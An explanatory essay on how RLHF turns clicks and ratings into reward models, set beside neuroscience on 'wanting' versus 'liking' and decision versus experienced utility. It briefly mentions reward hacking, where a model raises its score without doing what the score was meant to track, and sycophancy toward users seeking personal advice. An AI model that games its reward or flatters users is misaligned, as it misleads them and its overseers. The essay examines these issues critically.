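# Wanting, liking and what human feedback to AI models measures

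## How human feedback trains AI models, and what it is assumed to measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's reactions to what the models write. People compare or rate answers, and developers train a second model to predict those reactions. They then train the first model to write answers that the second model predicts people will like. The method is for cases where nobody can write down in advance what makes an answer good. Nathan Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A program can't determine which poem is better the way it can check a sum, because the choice depends on preference rather than correctness.

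A person then chooses an answer, and the choice enters a dataset. Why they chose it is much less settled. The dataset records the same click whether they chose the answer because it was accurate, because it was pleasant to read, or only because they had to click something before the next task would load.

Suppose a user with a salaried job, four months of savings and an idea for a catering business asks a chatbot about a plan to resign at the end of the month. One answer warmly praises the user's courage and offers to draft the resignation letter. The other points out that the savings will probably run out before a new catering firm can pay a wage, and suggests finding two regular clients before resigning. The second answer is more useful, but the user does not want to hear it. Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, has a milder example, with a warm reply and a blunt one to somebody panicking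 about a presentation. Those two replies give nearly the same advice and differ only in tone. In the resignation example, the warmer answer gives less useful advice, and a single click has to cover both tone and substance.

### From a comparison to a trained model

After its first training, on huge amounts of text, a language model only continues the text it is given. The RLHF Book shows this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model adds George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of web pages, including a search result about plant breeders' rights. Developers therefore begin by training the model on example questions and answers until it replies as an assistant would. The steps after that follow a recipe that OpenAI set with its InstructGPT model in 2022.

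The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*. The person may also rate how strongly they prefer one answer. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint for this, though the developers reduced each rating to one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer for training. "Chosen" means only that the person preferred that answer to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

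Next comes the reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these scores to choices:

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores the encouraging answer 1.6 and the unwelcome one 0.5. The difference is 1.1, and sigmoid(1.1) is about 0.75, so the model predicts that raters will choose the encouraging answer about three times in four. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5.

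Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is −ln(0.75), or about 0.29, if the person picked the encouraging answer, and −ln(0.25), or about 1.39, if the person picked the unwelcome one. The program then adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. In this example, a choice against the model's prediction changes the gap between the scores three times as much as a choice that matches it, and in the opposite direction. If people pick the encouraging answer three times as often as the unwelcome one, these adjustments cancel and the gap stays at 1.1.

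A reward model's prediction of which of two answers a person will prefer depends only on the gap between their scores. Adding 100 to both scores changes no prediction, so a score has no natural zero. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an account of how a team at Amazon trained a model, reports the scores that one reward model gave to answers in several public collections of human comparisons. The answers that people had chosen averaged 17.06 in one collection and −4.23 in another, well below even the rejected answers in the first. The team warns against ranking the collections by these numbers. A score places an answer relative to other answers to the same prompt, so a negative score need not mean that anybody disliked the answer.

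In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to read these answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the method, describes the whole procedure as inferring a hidden reward function from noisy human preferences and then using it to steer the model.

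One variant, Direct Preference Optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. In another, the reward model reasons in words before it scores. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes a conversation and two candidate answers, works through the strengths and weaknesses of each, and then produces two helpfulness scores and a ranking. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that several recent works found that such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry reward models and leave less room for reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without producing what the reward was meant to track. These reward models still depend on human judgement, because they are trained to match recorded rankings and scores, most of which come from people.

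### Where human feedback still matters in 2026

Much of the training after the first stage now uses rewards that a program can check, such as a correct final answer in mathematics or code that passes its tests. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA used such rewards for its main stage of reinforcement learning, with 21 training environments covering mathematics, code, science, safety and tool use. It still used its reward model built on human preferences during that stage, and finished with a separate round of RLHF to improve the "overall interaction quality".

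Chang and colleagues at Amazon put RLHF last of eight stages and used it for open-ended quality, where no checker exists. The gain was largest in creative writing, where the model's win rate on a standard set of prompts, as judged by an AI, rose from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent. They also ran RLHF late because a learned reward is easier to game than a checkable one, and a late start gives the model less time to exploit it. They bought no new human judgements and relied on an existing open reward model. Lambert reports that many newer teams do the same, or have AI models make the comparisons, because collecting human data is slow and expensive.

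So human feedback now makes up a smaller share of training, and is used for questions that have no answer key, such as whether to resign from a job. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to a degree it had not seen even a year before. In those conversations, a pleasing answer can easily differ from a good one.

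### Who supplies the feedback

The feedback comes in three forms. A pairwise comparison records which of two answers a person chose as better. A rating is a score or reaction to a single answer or conversation, such as the thumbs and emoji under a chatbot's reply. Engagement data record behaviour, such as how long a session lasts and whether the user sends another message or comes back next week. People produce these three kinds of data in very different situations.

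Paid annotators compare answers as a job, following guidelines that somebody else wrote. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from NVIDIA, used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, and three to five of them judged each sample independently. The guidelines told them to mark an answer down if it was in the wrong language, and to check whether code had enough comments to be readable. Lambert describes such instructions as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, which the buyer and the data vendor agree on together, and gives about $500,000 as the price of one of the smaller contracts. Lambert's *Lecture 8* still lists as open whether annotators follow the instructions or their own values, and whether judgements made at work carry over to the people who will use the product.

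On Arena, the best known of the public leaderboards, volunteers type their own prompts, read answers from two unnamed models and pick one, as Arena's *How It Works* explains. The models' names appear after the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* adds that only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. Arena computes the ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to whole models instead of single answers. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, put the totals in 2026 at more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, although some of the site's modes take no votes. Arena also passes some of the feedback on to developers, and NVIDIA's engineers trained the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Super* partly on a published collection of Arena votes.

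Ordinary users give feedback while they are busy with something else. They click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, sometimes choose between two answers shown side by side, and then carry on or close the window. OpenAI has described two uses for this feedback. An April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals in training. Before a launch, the company also tests a candidate model with a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. In OpenAI's description, usage helps decide which model is released to everyone but does not appear as a training reward. However, a company that keeps releasing whichever version people use more is still selecting for usage.

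### What developers assume the feedback measures

People who design psychological tests distinguish the construct, the state they hope to measure, from the indicator, the observable response they use to measure it. In an algebra exam, the construct is knowledge of algebra and the indicator is the mark. A pupil who copies from a neighbour can get a good mark without knowing algebra. In RLHF the indicator is a click, a rating or a log entry, and developers usually say the construct is "human preferences" or "helpfulness".

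Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, show how loose the word "helpful" is. One annotator takes it to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third looks for something they could act on. Of the two answers about resigning, the annotator who looks for support may well choose the encouraging one, and the annotator who looks for information may well choose the unwelcome one. Both would have followed the instructions, but they would be measuring different constructs under one label. Asking them again next month would not reveal this, since each would probably choose the same way.

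The same paper sets out three assumptions in standard practice. The first is that the person has a preference about the answers. The second is that the task captures this preference rather than the effects of wording, layout or time pressure. The third is that where people disagree, combining many responses recovers the true signal. Researchers have mostly debated the third, because disagreement may reflect real differences in values that averaging removes. For example, a three-to-one vote for the encouraging answer gives a fitted gap of 1.1 whether four people lean mildly towards it or three are certain and the fourth is appalled. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two instead. They argue that the best way to combine preferences hardly matters until somebody has established that the responses are preferences.

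They accept that the model works reasonably well when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many tasks plausibly meet these conditions, especially those where one answer is plainly better. If one of the two answers had misread the user's savings as four years' worth, almost any annotator could have marked it down, and that judgment would have meant what developers take it to mean. Problems arise with questions that depend on values or that the annotator has never thought about.

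Using a single number as the score also assumes that preferences can be represented on one scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet certain conditions. For instance, a person who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Lambert argues that RLHF relies on this result to justify its single score but meets essentially none of the conditions, because preferences drift during labelling, shift with framing and have many dimensions. This is a serious objection to treating the score as a quantity of human value, but a weaker one to using it as a forecast, since a reward model can predict clicks quite well even when no consistent preference lies behind them.

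Suppose a vote goes to the encouraging answer for the user who wants to resign. If a paid annotator cast it, they were following guidelines to judge advice meant for a stranger, and may have felt neither drawn to the answer nor pleased by it. If the user cast it, they may have done so mainly out of relief. In either case, the vote shows that the voter chose this answer over one particular alternative.

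A thumbs-up shows less about the alternatives, because the user has normally seen only one answer. They may have given it because they enjoyed being encouraged, or because they appreciated the offer to draft the letter. It doesn't show how they would have rated the warning about savings.

The length of a conversation is even harder to interpret. A user who sends twenty more messages after the encouraging answer could be enjoying the exchange, getting the letter written, or coming back again and again without much enjoyment. The last is possible because the pull of a reward ("wanting") and the pleasure of it ("liking") are separate processes in the brain. The same number of messages after the unwelcome answer could come from a user who is arguing with it or from one who has started to work out a budget. The vote, the thumbs rating and the log don't record whether the user would be glad, six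 months later, to have had that answer.

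## "Wanting" and "liking" as separate brain processes

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, neuroscientists at the University of Michigan who study reward, mostly in rats, gave "wanting" and "liking" their technical sense. In everyday speech both words describe conscious experiences. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, put them in quotation marks to refer to underlying processes that normally produce those experiences but can also occur without them. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction to a reward as the animal receives it. "Wanting", which they also call incentive salience, is the pull of a reward or of a cue for it. For example, a tone that repeatedly comes before food at first only signals that food is coming, but later it also holds the animal's attention and draws it closer.

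"Wanting" also differs from cognitive desire, the conscious wish for a goal that a person believes an action will bring about. The user who hopes to leave a salaried job and open a catering business has a cognitive desire. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, attribute such desires largely to the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, and "wanting" more to deeper systems, including cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine. The two usually coincide but can conflict, as when crack cocaine users sometimes scrabble after white granules that they know are not cocaine.

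### How researchers measure the two in rats

Most tests of reward record what an animal chooses, how much it eats or how hard it will work for food. All of these tests require the animal to pursue the reward, so they measure "wanting". Treating them as measures of pleasure assumes that animals pursue things exactly as much as they enjoy them, which is the point in question. A chatbot user's choice between two answers is weak evidence of enjoyment for the same reason.

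Researchers measure "liking" separately by observing facial reactions to tastes. Human babies react differently to sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born, before they could have learned to adjust their expressions for other people. Apes and monkeys make similar faces, and rats have their own version. In the taste reactivity test, an experimenter implants a thin tube that opens inside a rat's mouth, runs a millilitre of solution through it over a minute, films the face from below and counts the reactions in slow motion. Tongue protrusions and paw licks count as "liking", while gapes, chin rubs and flailing forelimbs count as disgust. The experimenter delivers the solution whether or not the rat wants it, so the test works even in animals that never feed themselves.

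The rat's facial reactions don't settle whether it consciously feels anything. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux holds that an emotion is always a conscious feeling, and that animals may react without having one. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, answers that nobody can be certain of another adult's feelings either, and that researchers can work out the rules of a process without knowing how it feels. The conclusions from the rat experiments depend only on the facial reactions tracking how good the taste is to the rat at that moment. Hunger and learned aversions both change a rat's reaction to the same taste, which suggests that they do.

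To measure "wanting", researchers use cues. They might extend a metal lever into the cage just before each delivery of food and see whether the rat comes to approach the lever itself. Some rats sniff, nibble and bite it almost as if it were the food. Researchers can also present a cue when no food is available and measure how much harder the animal works while the cue is present. In a third test, they check whether the animal will work just to make the cue appear, though Berridge and colleagues trust this test less because habit could sometimes explain the result.

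### Removing dopamine, and adding it

In the 1980s the leading theory was that dopamine produces the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. This fitted the fact that animals work less for food when a drug blocks their dopamine receptors. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall believing the theory too and expecting such drugs to weaken rats' facial reactions to sugar. The drugs left those reactions unchanged. Another group found signs that one blocker gradually reduced "liking" if the taste continued for more than a few minutes, but a later collaborative study failed to reproduce the crucial result.

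Berridge and Robinson then tried to remove nearly all the dopamine. They injected 28 rats with a poison that destroys dopamine-carrying fibres, and ten others with the same liquid without the poison. Rats with this kind of damage starve even when food is available, although they can still walk, chew and swallow, so the experimenters fed them by tube. They reported results only for the twelve rats that were still eating nothing 17 days after the operation. These rats made as many "liking" reactions to sugar as healthy rats did, and both groups made more of them to a strong solution than to a weak one.

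The reactions might have been brainstem reflexes that continued after the rest of the brain had lost its pleasure. To test this, Berridge and Robinson paired a new, pleasant taste with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. A rat whose forebrain no longer controls its brainstem can't learn a new reaction this way. The dopamine-depleted rats did learn, and began to react to the taste with disgust. They also showed more "liking" after diazepam, a sedative that makes food more palatable to rats.

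On average, the twelve rats had lost 90 per cent of their dopamine in the neostriatum and 74 per cent in the nucleus accumbens. Both are parts of the striatum, the deep brain region that receives most of the brain's dopamine. Eight of the rats had lost more than 98 per cent in the neostriatum, but their average loss in the accumbens was 85 per cent. Only three had lost more than 99 per cent in both. The usual summary, that these animals had lost 98 to 99 per cent of their striatal dopamine, is therefore true of only some of them. Because the evidence that "liking" survives almost complete dopamine loss comes from very few animals, the drug results matter as independent support.

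Experiments that increased "wanting" also found that it could change without a matching change in "liking". Berridge and his colleague Valenstein ran an electric current into the lateral hypothalamus, an area where stimulation makes rats eat. The rats ate avidly while the current was on, but their faces showed no extra "liking", and if anything a little more disgust. The current excites many kinds of cell, so this experiment alone can't show that dopamine was responsible. Amphetamine, which raises dopamine activity, tests dopamine's role more directly. When researchers injected it into the nucleus accumbens, rats worked harder for sugar, but only during the 30 seconds when a sugar cue was present. Their "liking" of the sugar did not rise.

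### Hedonic hotspots

To find what produces pleasure if dopamine doesn't, Berridge and colleagues injected tiny amounts of drugs at different points in rats' brains and watched for more "liking" of sugar. They found a few small sites, which they call hedonic hotspots, where opioids, the family of chemicals that includes morphine, increase "liking". One hotspot in the nucleus accumbens measures about a cubic millimetre, less than a tenth of that structure. An opioid drug injected there doubles or triples the number of "liking" reactions. A second hotspot lies at the back of the ventral pallidum, a nearby region that receives signals from the accumbens. The two seem to depend on each other, because blocking opioid receptors in one can cancel the extra "liking" that a drug produces in the other.

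Almost everywhere in the accumbens outside the hotspots, the same opioid makes rats eat more without raising "liking", and at one "coldspot" it makes them eat more while lowering "liking". So opioids can increase "wanting" over a wide area but "liking" only in a small part of it. Berridge and colleagues conclude that the brain has more ways of producing "wanting" than "liking", and that these are more widespread and easier to activate. This would explain why rats and people can so easily pursue something more than they enjoy it.

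### Patients, and the growth of "wanting" in addiction

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells, so patients are a rough human counterpart to the dopamine-depleted rats. Robinson and Berridge report that patients whom doctors had described as unable to feel pleasure still gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about those and other rewards. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach, 2015) reviews similar evidence that people with depression or schizophrenia are often less motivated to seek rewards, while some of their conscious enjoyment is surprisingly intact. This human evidence comes mostly from verbal ratings rather than facial reactions, so it bears on conscious liking and only indirectly on the process that the rat experiments measure.

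Addiction is the opposite case, in which people "want" a drug more than they "like" it. The older explanation, that people first take drugs for pleasure and later to avoid withdrawal, doesn't account for why cocaine is addictive even though its withdrawal is fairly mild, or why people relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended. In 1993, Robinson and Berridge proposed another mechanism, incentive sensitization. In vulnerable people, repeated doses make the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to the places and objects associated with it, and this change can last for years. Because dopamine drives "wanting" and not "liking", the "wanting" grows while the pleasure stays the same or falls.

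The sensitized system produces bursts of "wanting" when the person encounters or vividly imagines a cue, rather than being constantly overactive. Stress or excitement can make the bursts stronger. Someone may therefore sincerely want to stop and expect little enjoyment, but still feel a powerful urge when passing a certain street corner.

Robinson and Berridge claim that this explains compulsive drug use, not all drug use. Between 25 and 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and many who misuse drugs in their twenties stop on their own in their thirties or forties. Robinson and Berridge also accept that some people take drugs mainly to relieve distress. They cite several recent human studies in which "wanting" and liking diverged in addiction.

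### A formula for "wanting"

In the simplest learning models, a cue that predicts a reward has a value based on past experience, and that value changes only when new experience contradicts it. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, argue that this can't fully explain "wanting", because a cue's pull can change instantly with the state of the body. For example, the smell of bread is more tempting before lunch than after it, even if the person has learned nothing new about bread in between.

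Their starting point is the standard formula for the learned value V of a cue:

V(now) = r + γV(next)

Here r is the reward tied directly to the cue, V(next) is the value of whatever follows, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Zhang and colleagues add a factor κ (kappa) for the current state of the body, in one of two ways:

"wanting" = κr + γV(next)

"wanting" = r + log κ + γV(next)

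If the body is in the same state as during learning, κ is 1 and both formulas return the learned value. An appetite or a drug can raise κ above 1, and being full lowers it below 1. Each appetite has its own κ, so a need for salt changes the pull of salt cues but not of sugar cues.

The multiplying version suits most cases. With κ at 2, a food cue with a learned value of 1.3 exerts a pull of 2.6. But because κ is always positive, multiplying can never make a repellent cue attractive. With κ at 5, a cue with a learned value of −1.3 would go to −6.5 and repel the animal even more. The adding version can make such a cue attractive because it adds the natural logarithm of κ to the learned value. Zhang and colleagues simulate this with a learned value of −1.3 and values of κ up to 5. The logarithm of 5 is about 1.61, so the pull becomes −1.3 + 1.61, or about +0.31, and the animal approaches. Any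 κ above roughly 3.7 would make the pull positive.

A negative κ would also change the sign of each value, but it would reverse the order of preference. Of three salt solutions, the rat would come to prefer the one it had found most disgusting. Zhang and colleagues point out that in real reversals, the option the animal disliked least often remains the best. Adding the same amount to every value preserves that order.

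### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Mike Robinson (not Terry Robinson) and Berridge tested the idea in twelve rats in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). Each time one lever came out of the wall, with its own sound, a tube delivered a pulse of salt solution into the rat's mouth. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats reliably gaped at the taste. A second lever was followed by sugar, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and retreated from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

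One night the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so this state was new to them. The next day the salt lever came out again, but no salt followed. The first time it appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. One rat went to the slot in the wall before the lever had emerged. The sugar lever was no more attractive than before, and the rats still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Once the rats recovered their sodium balance, the salt lever lost much of its attraction.

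At that first appearance, every rat had only ever found this solution disgusting, so a value that only stored past experience would have kept them away. In the model's terms, r was still negative and κ had jumped. Robinson and Berridge doubt that the rats reasoned that they needed salt and that the lever meant salt, because in earlier experiments rats in the same condition did not repeat actions that had once produced salt until they had tasted it again. They propose that the lever brought back a memory of the taste, and the brain gave that memory a new value on the spot.

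The experiment is weaker evidence of "wanting" without "liking" than its fame might suggest, because "liking" changed too. When the sodium-starved rats later received the salt solution, they made "liking" reactions 40 times as often as on any earlier day. More than 80 per cent of them had already made some "liking" faces at the lever, before any salt arrived. The experiment therefore shows that present "wanting" can differ from past "liking". The evidence that "wanting" can exceed present "liking" comes from the electrode and amphetamine experiments.

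The role of dopamine in the salt result is also uncertain. In separate rats, the combination of sodium need and salt lever produced a large rise in activity in the dopamine-releasing area of the midbrain and in the regions it supplies. But the experimenters did not block dopamine to see whether the attraction would vanish. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on rats' appetite for salt. This doesn't refute the dopamine explanation, because appetite for salt is not the same as attraction to a lever, but the salt experiment doesn't prove that explanation either. κ is also not the only way to model the effect. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) models salt appetite by giving an ordinary learning system a drive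 that depends on how far the body is from its normal balance.

A better test of dopamine's part in the formula used two cues in a row, followed by sugar. The sugar comes directly after the second cue, so κ multiplies the sugar's value at that cue. At the first cue r is zero, so κ has no effect. Suppose the sugar is worth 1, γ is 0.8 and a drug raises κ from 1 to 2. The first cue's value stays at 0.8 and the second's rises from 1 to 2. Zhang and colleagues gave rats amphetamine, or sensitized them with a course of it a month earlier, and recorded from cells in the ventral pallidum. The drug increased firing mainly at the second cue, when "wanting" is greatest, rather than at the first cue, which was the earliest sign of the sugar, or at the sugar itself.

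### Drug studies in people

Some human studies fit the simple rule that many people take from the rat work, that dopamine is for "wanting" and opioids are for "liking", but others don't. Robinson and Berridge list several that fit, in which suppressing dopamine reduced how much people wanted a reward, including a drug, but not how much they liked it.

Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, gave 131 healthy volunteers a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo, and then offered them food and gentle touch. Theirs is one of the few human studies to come close to the method used in rats, because they measured facial movements as well as ratings and physical effort. Both drugs reduced effort, and both made people's facial expressions more negative while they waited for the reward, especially for food.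 Under the simple rule that dopamine drives wanting and opioids drive liking, the opioid blocker should not have affected responses during the wait. An earlier experiment, *Dopamine D2/3- and μ-opioid receptor antagonists reduce cue-induced responding and reward impulsivity* (2016), also found that both kinds of blocker weakened people's responses to reward cues.

*Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* (2021) reports a result that goes further against the rule. An opioid blocker reduced how much people said they wanted various goods other than food and drink, but did not change how much they said they liked them. The human evidence linking opioids to pleasure itself is mixed. *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism* (2018) supports a link, but notes that earlier studies of opioid blockers had conflicting results.

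Research on music suggests that dopamine may contribute to "liking" as well as "wanting". Ferreri and colleagues (2019) gave people either levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, or risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors. According to a review, *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder* (2022), levodopa strengthened people's responses to music and risperidone weakened them. The review interprets this as evidence that dopamine helps to cause musical pleasure. If so, dopamine affects the pleasure of music even though it does not affect rats' "liking" for sugar. This difference may arise because much of the enjoyment of music lies in anticipating what comes next, which would make "wanting" part of the pleasure. The same review describes a study in which dopamine release was more prominent in the caudate during anticipation and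 in the nucleus accumbens during listening. That result is consistent with musical pleasure involving both "wanting" and "liking", but it doesn't show which of them the drugs changed.

These findings count against the rule about chemicals more than against the separation itself. In rats, opioids raise "wanting" almost everywhere in the accumbens but raise "liking" only in a spot the size of a pinhead. A pill that blocks opioid receptors throughout the brain should therefore weaken "wanting", and may well do so more reliably than it weakens "liking". Rating an object is also very different from tasting sugar, because the person judges the object without consuming it. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting')* (2019) reviews evidence from rats and people that surroundings change the appeal of heroin and cocaine in opposite directions,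 and argues that no model with a single dopamine mechanism can explain this. So when a drug changes someone's response to a reward, that change alone doesn't show whether the drug affected "wanting" or "liking".

### "Liking" as an early estimate

Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, uses reinforcement learning, which RLHF also draws on, to propose why animals would have both "wanting" and "liking" if the two can separate. Animals need the nourishment in food to survive, but digestion is slow, and an animal may have done many other things by the time it finishes. This makes it hard to learn which action led to the nourishment. On this account, "liking" is an immediate estimate of the food's value based on taste, while "wanting" in the long run follows the later signals from the gut.

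The mathematics lets the guess speed up learning without changing where learning ends. A learner adjusts its values by a prediction error, the difference between what happened and what it expected. Dayan adds a term for the change in a quantity φ (phi), which stands for how good the food tastes:

error = r + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + V(next) − V(now)

When an animal tastes something sweet, φ rises and the animal learns immediately that something good has happened. When digestion is complete, φ falls back to zero, exactly cancelling the earlier rise, so only the nourishment r determines the final value.

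Dayan simulates three flavours. The first is very sweet but has no nourishment (φ = 2, r = 0). Its value rises quickly over the first few tries, then falls to zero as the delayed disappointments accumulate. The second is nourishing but not sweet (φ = 0, r = 2), and its value climbs slowly to the highest level of the three. The third is moderate in both (φ = 1, r = 1), so the guess from sweetness is correct, and the animal learns the flavour's value quickly and keeps it. As far as Dayan knew, nobody had run this experiment with real animals. Indirect support comes from studies in which an animal licks one liquid while a tube delivers another to its stomach. They suggest that what reaches the gut influences long-run consumption more than taste does.

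Dayan accepts Berridge and Robinson's distinction between "wanting" and "liking" but nearly reverses their account of which process goes wrong. In their account of addiction, "wanting" is unreliable because it grows out of proportion to any benefit. In Dayan's simulation, the sweetener misleads "liking", and "wanting" ends up correct. Both accounts may be right in their own cases, since an addictive drug acts on the dopamine system without depending on signals from the gut. Lasting attraction is therefore no better evidence of a reward's worth than momentary pleasure, unless one knows how the attraction arose.

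The correction Dayan describes also requires that the consequence arrive and that the animal connect it with its cause. Even with food, animals given nourishing and empty pellets less than two minutes apart can confuse which pellet had which effect. It might take six months to find out whether advice to resign from a job was good. By analogy, the pleasure of reading an encouraging answer could go uncorrected for a long time, though Dayan's model is about food and nobody has tested it on advice.

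### Reading an answer as a reward

The reward system responds to much more than food and drugs. Brain scans have shown activity there when people win money, see a smiling face or play a video game about tanks. *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans* (2026) adds evidence that music engages one type of dopamine receptor, and cites other recent work that connects opioid receptors with pleasurable music. A welcome answer from a chatbot could plausibly engage the same system. But a scan alone can't separate "wanting" from "liking", because a region may become active as a cause of pleasure, as a result of it, or merely alongside it.

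The evidence on reading is thinner. Jacobs, Hofmann and Kinder (2016), in *On Elementary Affective Decisions*, review how people decide whether they like something, with special attention to literary texts. They observe that people make such decisions at a glance, often without knowing why and without expecting any benefit. A reader may take to an answer this quickly, but the observation doesn't establish whether the reader is drawn to it, is enjoying it or both. Dayan's model also extends to pictures, where the pleasure comes from an improvement in how well the visual system is prepared for what it will see next. But Dayan says it is less clear how the brain would represent "wanting" for pictures, or whether it does so at all.

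The method used with rats is hard to apply to people reading AI answers. It works because an experimenter can put sugar in a rat's mouth whether or not the rat wants it, but a reader has to keep reading to take in an answer, which already requires some "wanting" or some purpose. Facial expressions are also a less reliable sign of "liking" in readers, because adults control their expressions, and the difficulty of a useful paragraph may make a person frown.

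Researchers therefore mostly ask people about their wanting and liking. Berridge and colleagues developed a questionnaire for patients with compulsions, including Parkinson's patients whose medication had led to compulsive behaviour such as gambling. Patients report how much they usually want a reward beforehand and, separately, how much they enjoy it at the time. Rømer Thomsen and colleagues noted in 2015 that the questionnaire had not yet been tested on a large scale. One four-week trial has since looked for the same split between wanting and liking in users of AI chatbots.

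Eating leads to fullness, and the wanting for food then fades. Rømer Thomsen and colleagues mention the possibility that money and some other abstract rewards have only a brief stage like fullness, or none. A chatbot is available all day, and if its answers are like those rewards, a user could keep sending messages after the enjoyment had faded, with nothing like fullness to end the session. Incentive sensitization would be a stronger effect, because the wanting would grow from week to week. The best evidence for it comes from addictive drugs, and Robinson and Berridge discuss behavioural addictions only as a potential extension. It is still unknown whether conversation with an AI model can produce either effect.

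## Other things a favourable response can express

The user who asked about resigning might click on the encouraging answer without feeling drawn to it or enjoying it. They may want a resignation letter and believe that this answer will get them one, which is a cognitive desire. They may expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation (predicted enjoyment), or recall that a similar answer cheered them up last week (remembered enjoyment). They may think it is better written than the other answer, which is an evaluative judgement (a verdict that something is good by some standard). Or they may have thought carefully about their savings and their reasons and decided that they ought to want encouragement now, which is reflective endorsement (approval of one's own want or choice after informed thought).

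These states are easy to confuse because they usually occur together. Researchers have separated several of them by finding cases where they conflict, though those cases involve pain, jobs and prizes rather than chatbot answers.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Modern economists use it to mean the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions, which they infer from choices and then use to explain choices. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) calls Bentham's sense experienced utility and the modern one decision utility. A reward model's score is closer to decision utility, since developers fit it to choices and use it to predict further choices.

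Economists ignored experienced utility on the grounds that nobody could measure it, and that nobody needed to, because rational people who want pleasure will choose whatever gives them the most. Kahneman and colleagues answer the second point with an imaginary patient who has severe amnesia and owns two toasters. One gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast, but by the next morning he has forgotten, and he is as likely to use that toaster as the other. The toasters have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

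On measurement, they point out that people can report how they feel from moment to moment, for example by moving a knob while they watch a film. Let u(t) be the pleasure at moment t, with pain as a negative number and zero for a neutral moment. Kahneman and colleagues then ask how good a whole episode was. They assume that adding a neutral stretch changes nothing, that improving any moment never makes the whole worse, and that replacing one part with a better part improves the whole. They prove that total utility must then rank episodes by an area under a curve:

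total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

The function v may stretch or squeeze the scale, but it never reverses the order of pleasure levels, and it leaves zero at zero. Under this formula, an extra minute of pain can never improve an episode, and whether the worst minute comes first or last doesn't matter.

Memories and forecasts don't follow the formula, so the same paper has separate terms for them. Remembered utility is a person's later impression of how pleasant or unpleasant an episode was overall. Predicted utility is a belief about how pleasant a future episode will be. These are the remembered and predicted enjoyment in the resignation example.

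### Choosing what one does not expect to enjoy

Berridge and Aldridge (2008), in *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals*, connected these terms to the research on rats. "Liking" corresponds to experienced utility, and "wanting" is only one form of decision utility, because other states can also give an option weight. A person may book a dentist's appointment out of a cognitive desire for healthy teeth, without feeling any pull towards the dentist's chair. So a choice shows that one option had more decision utility than another, but not that "wanting" was the source.

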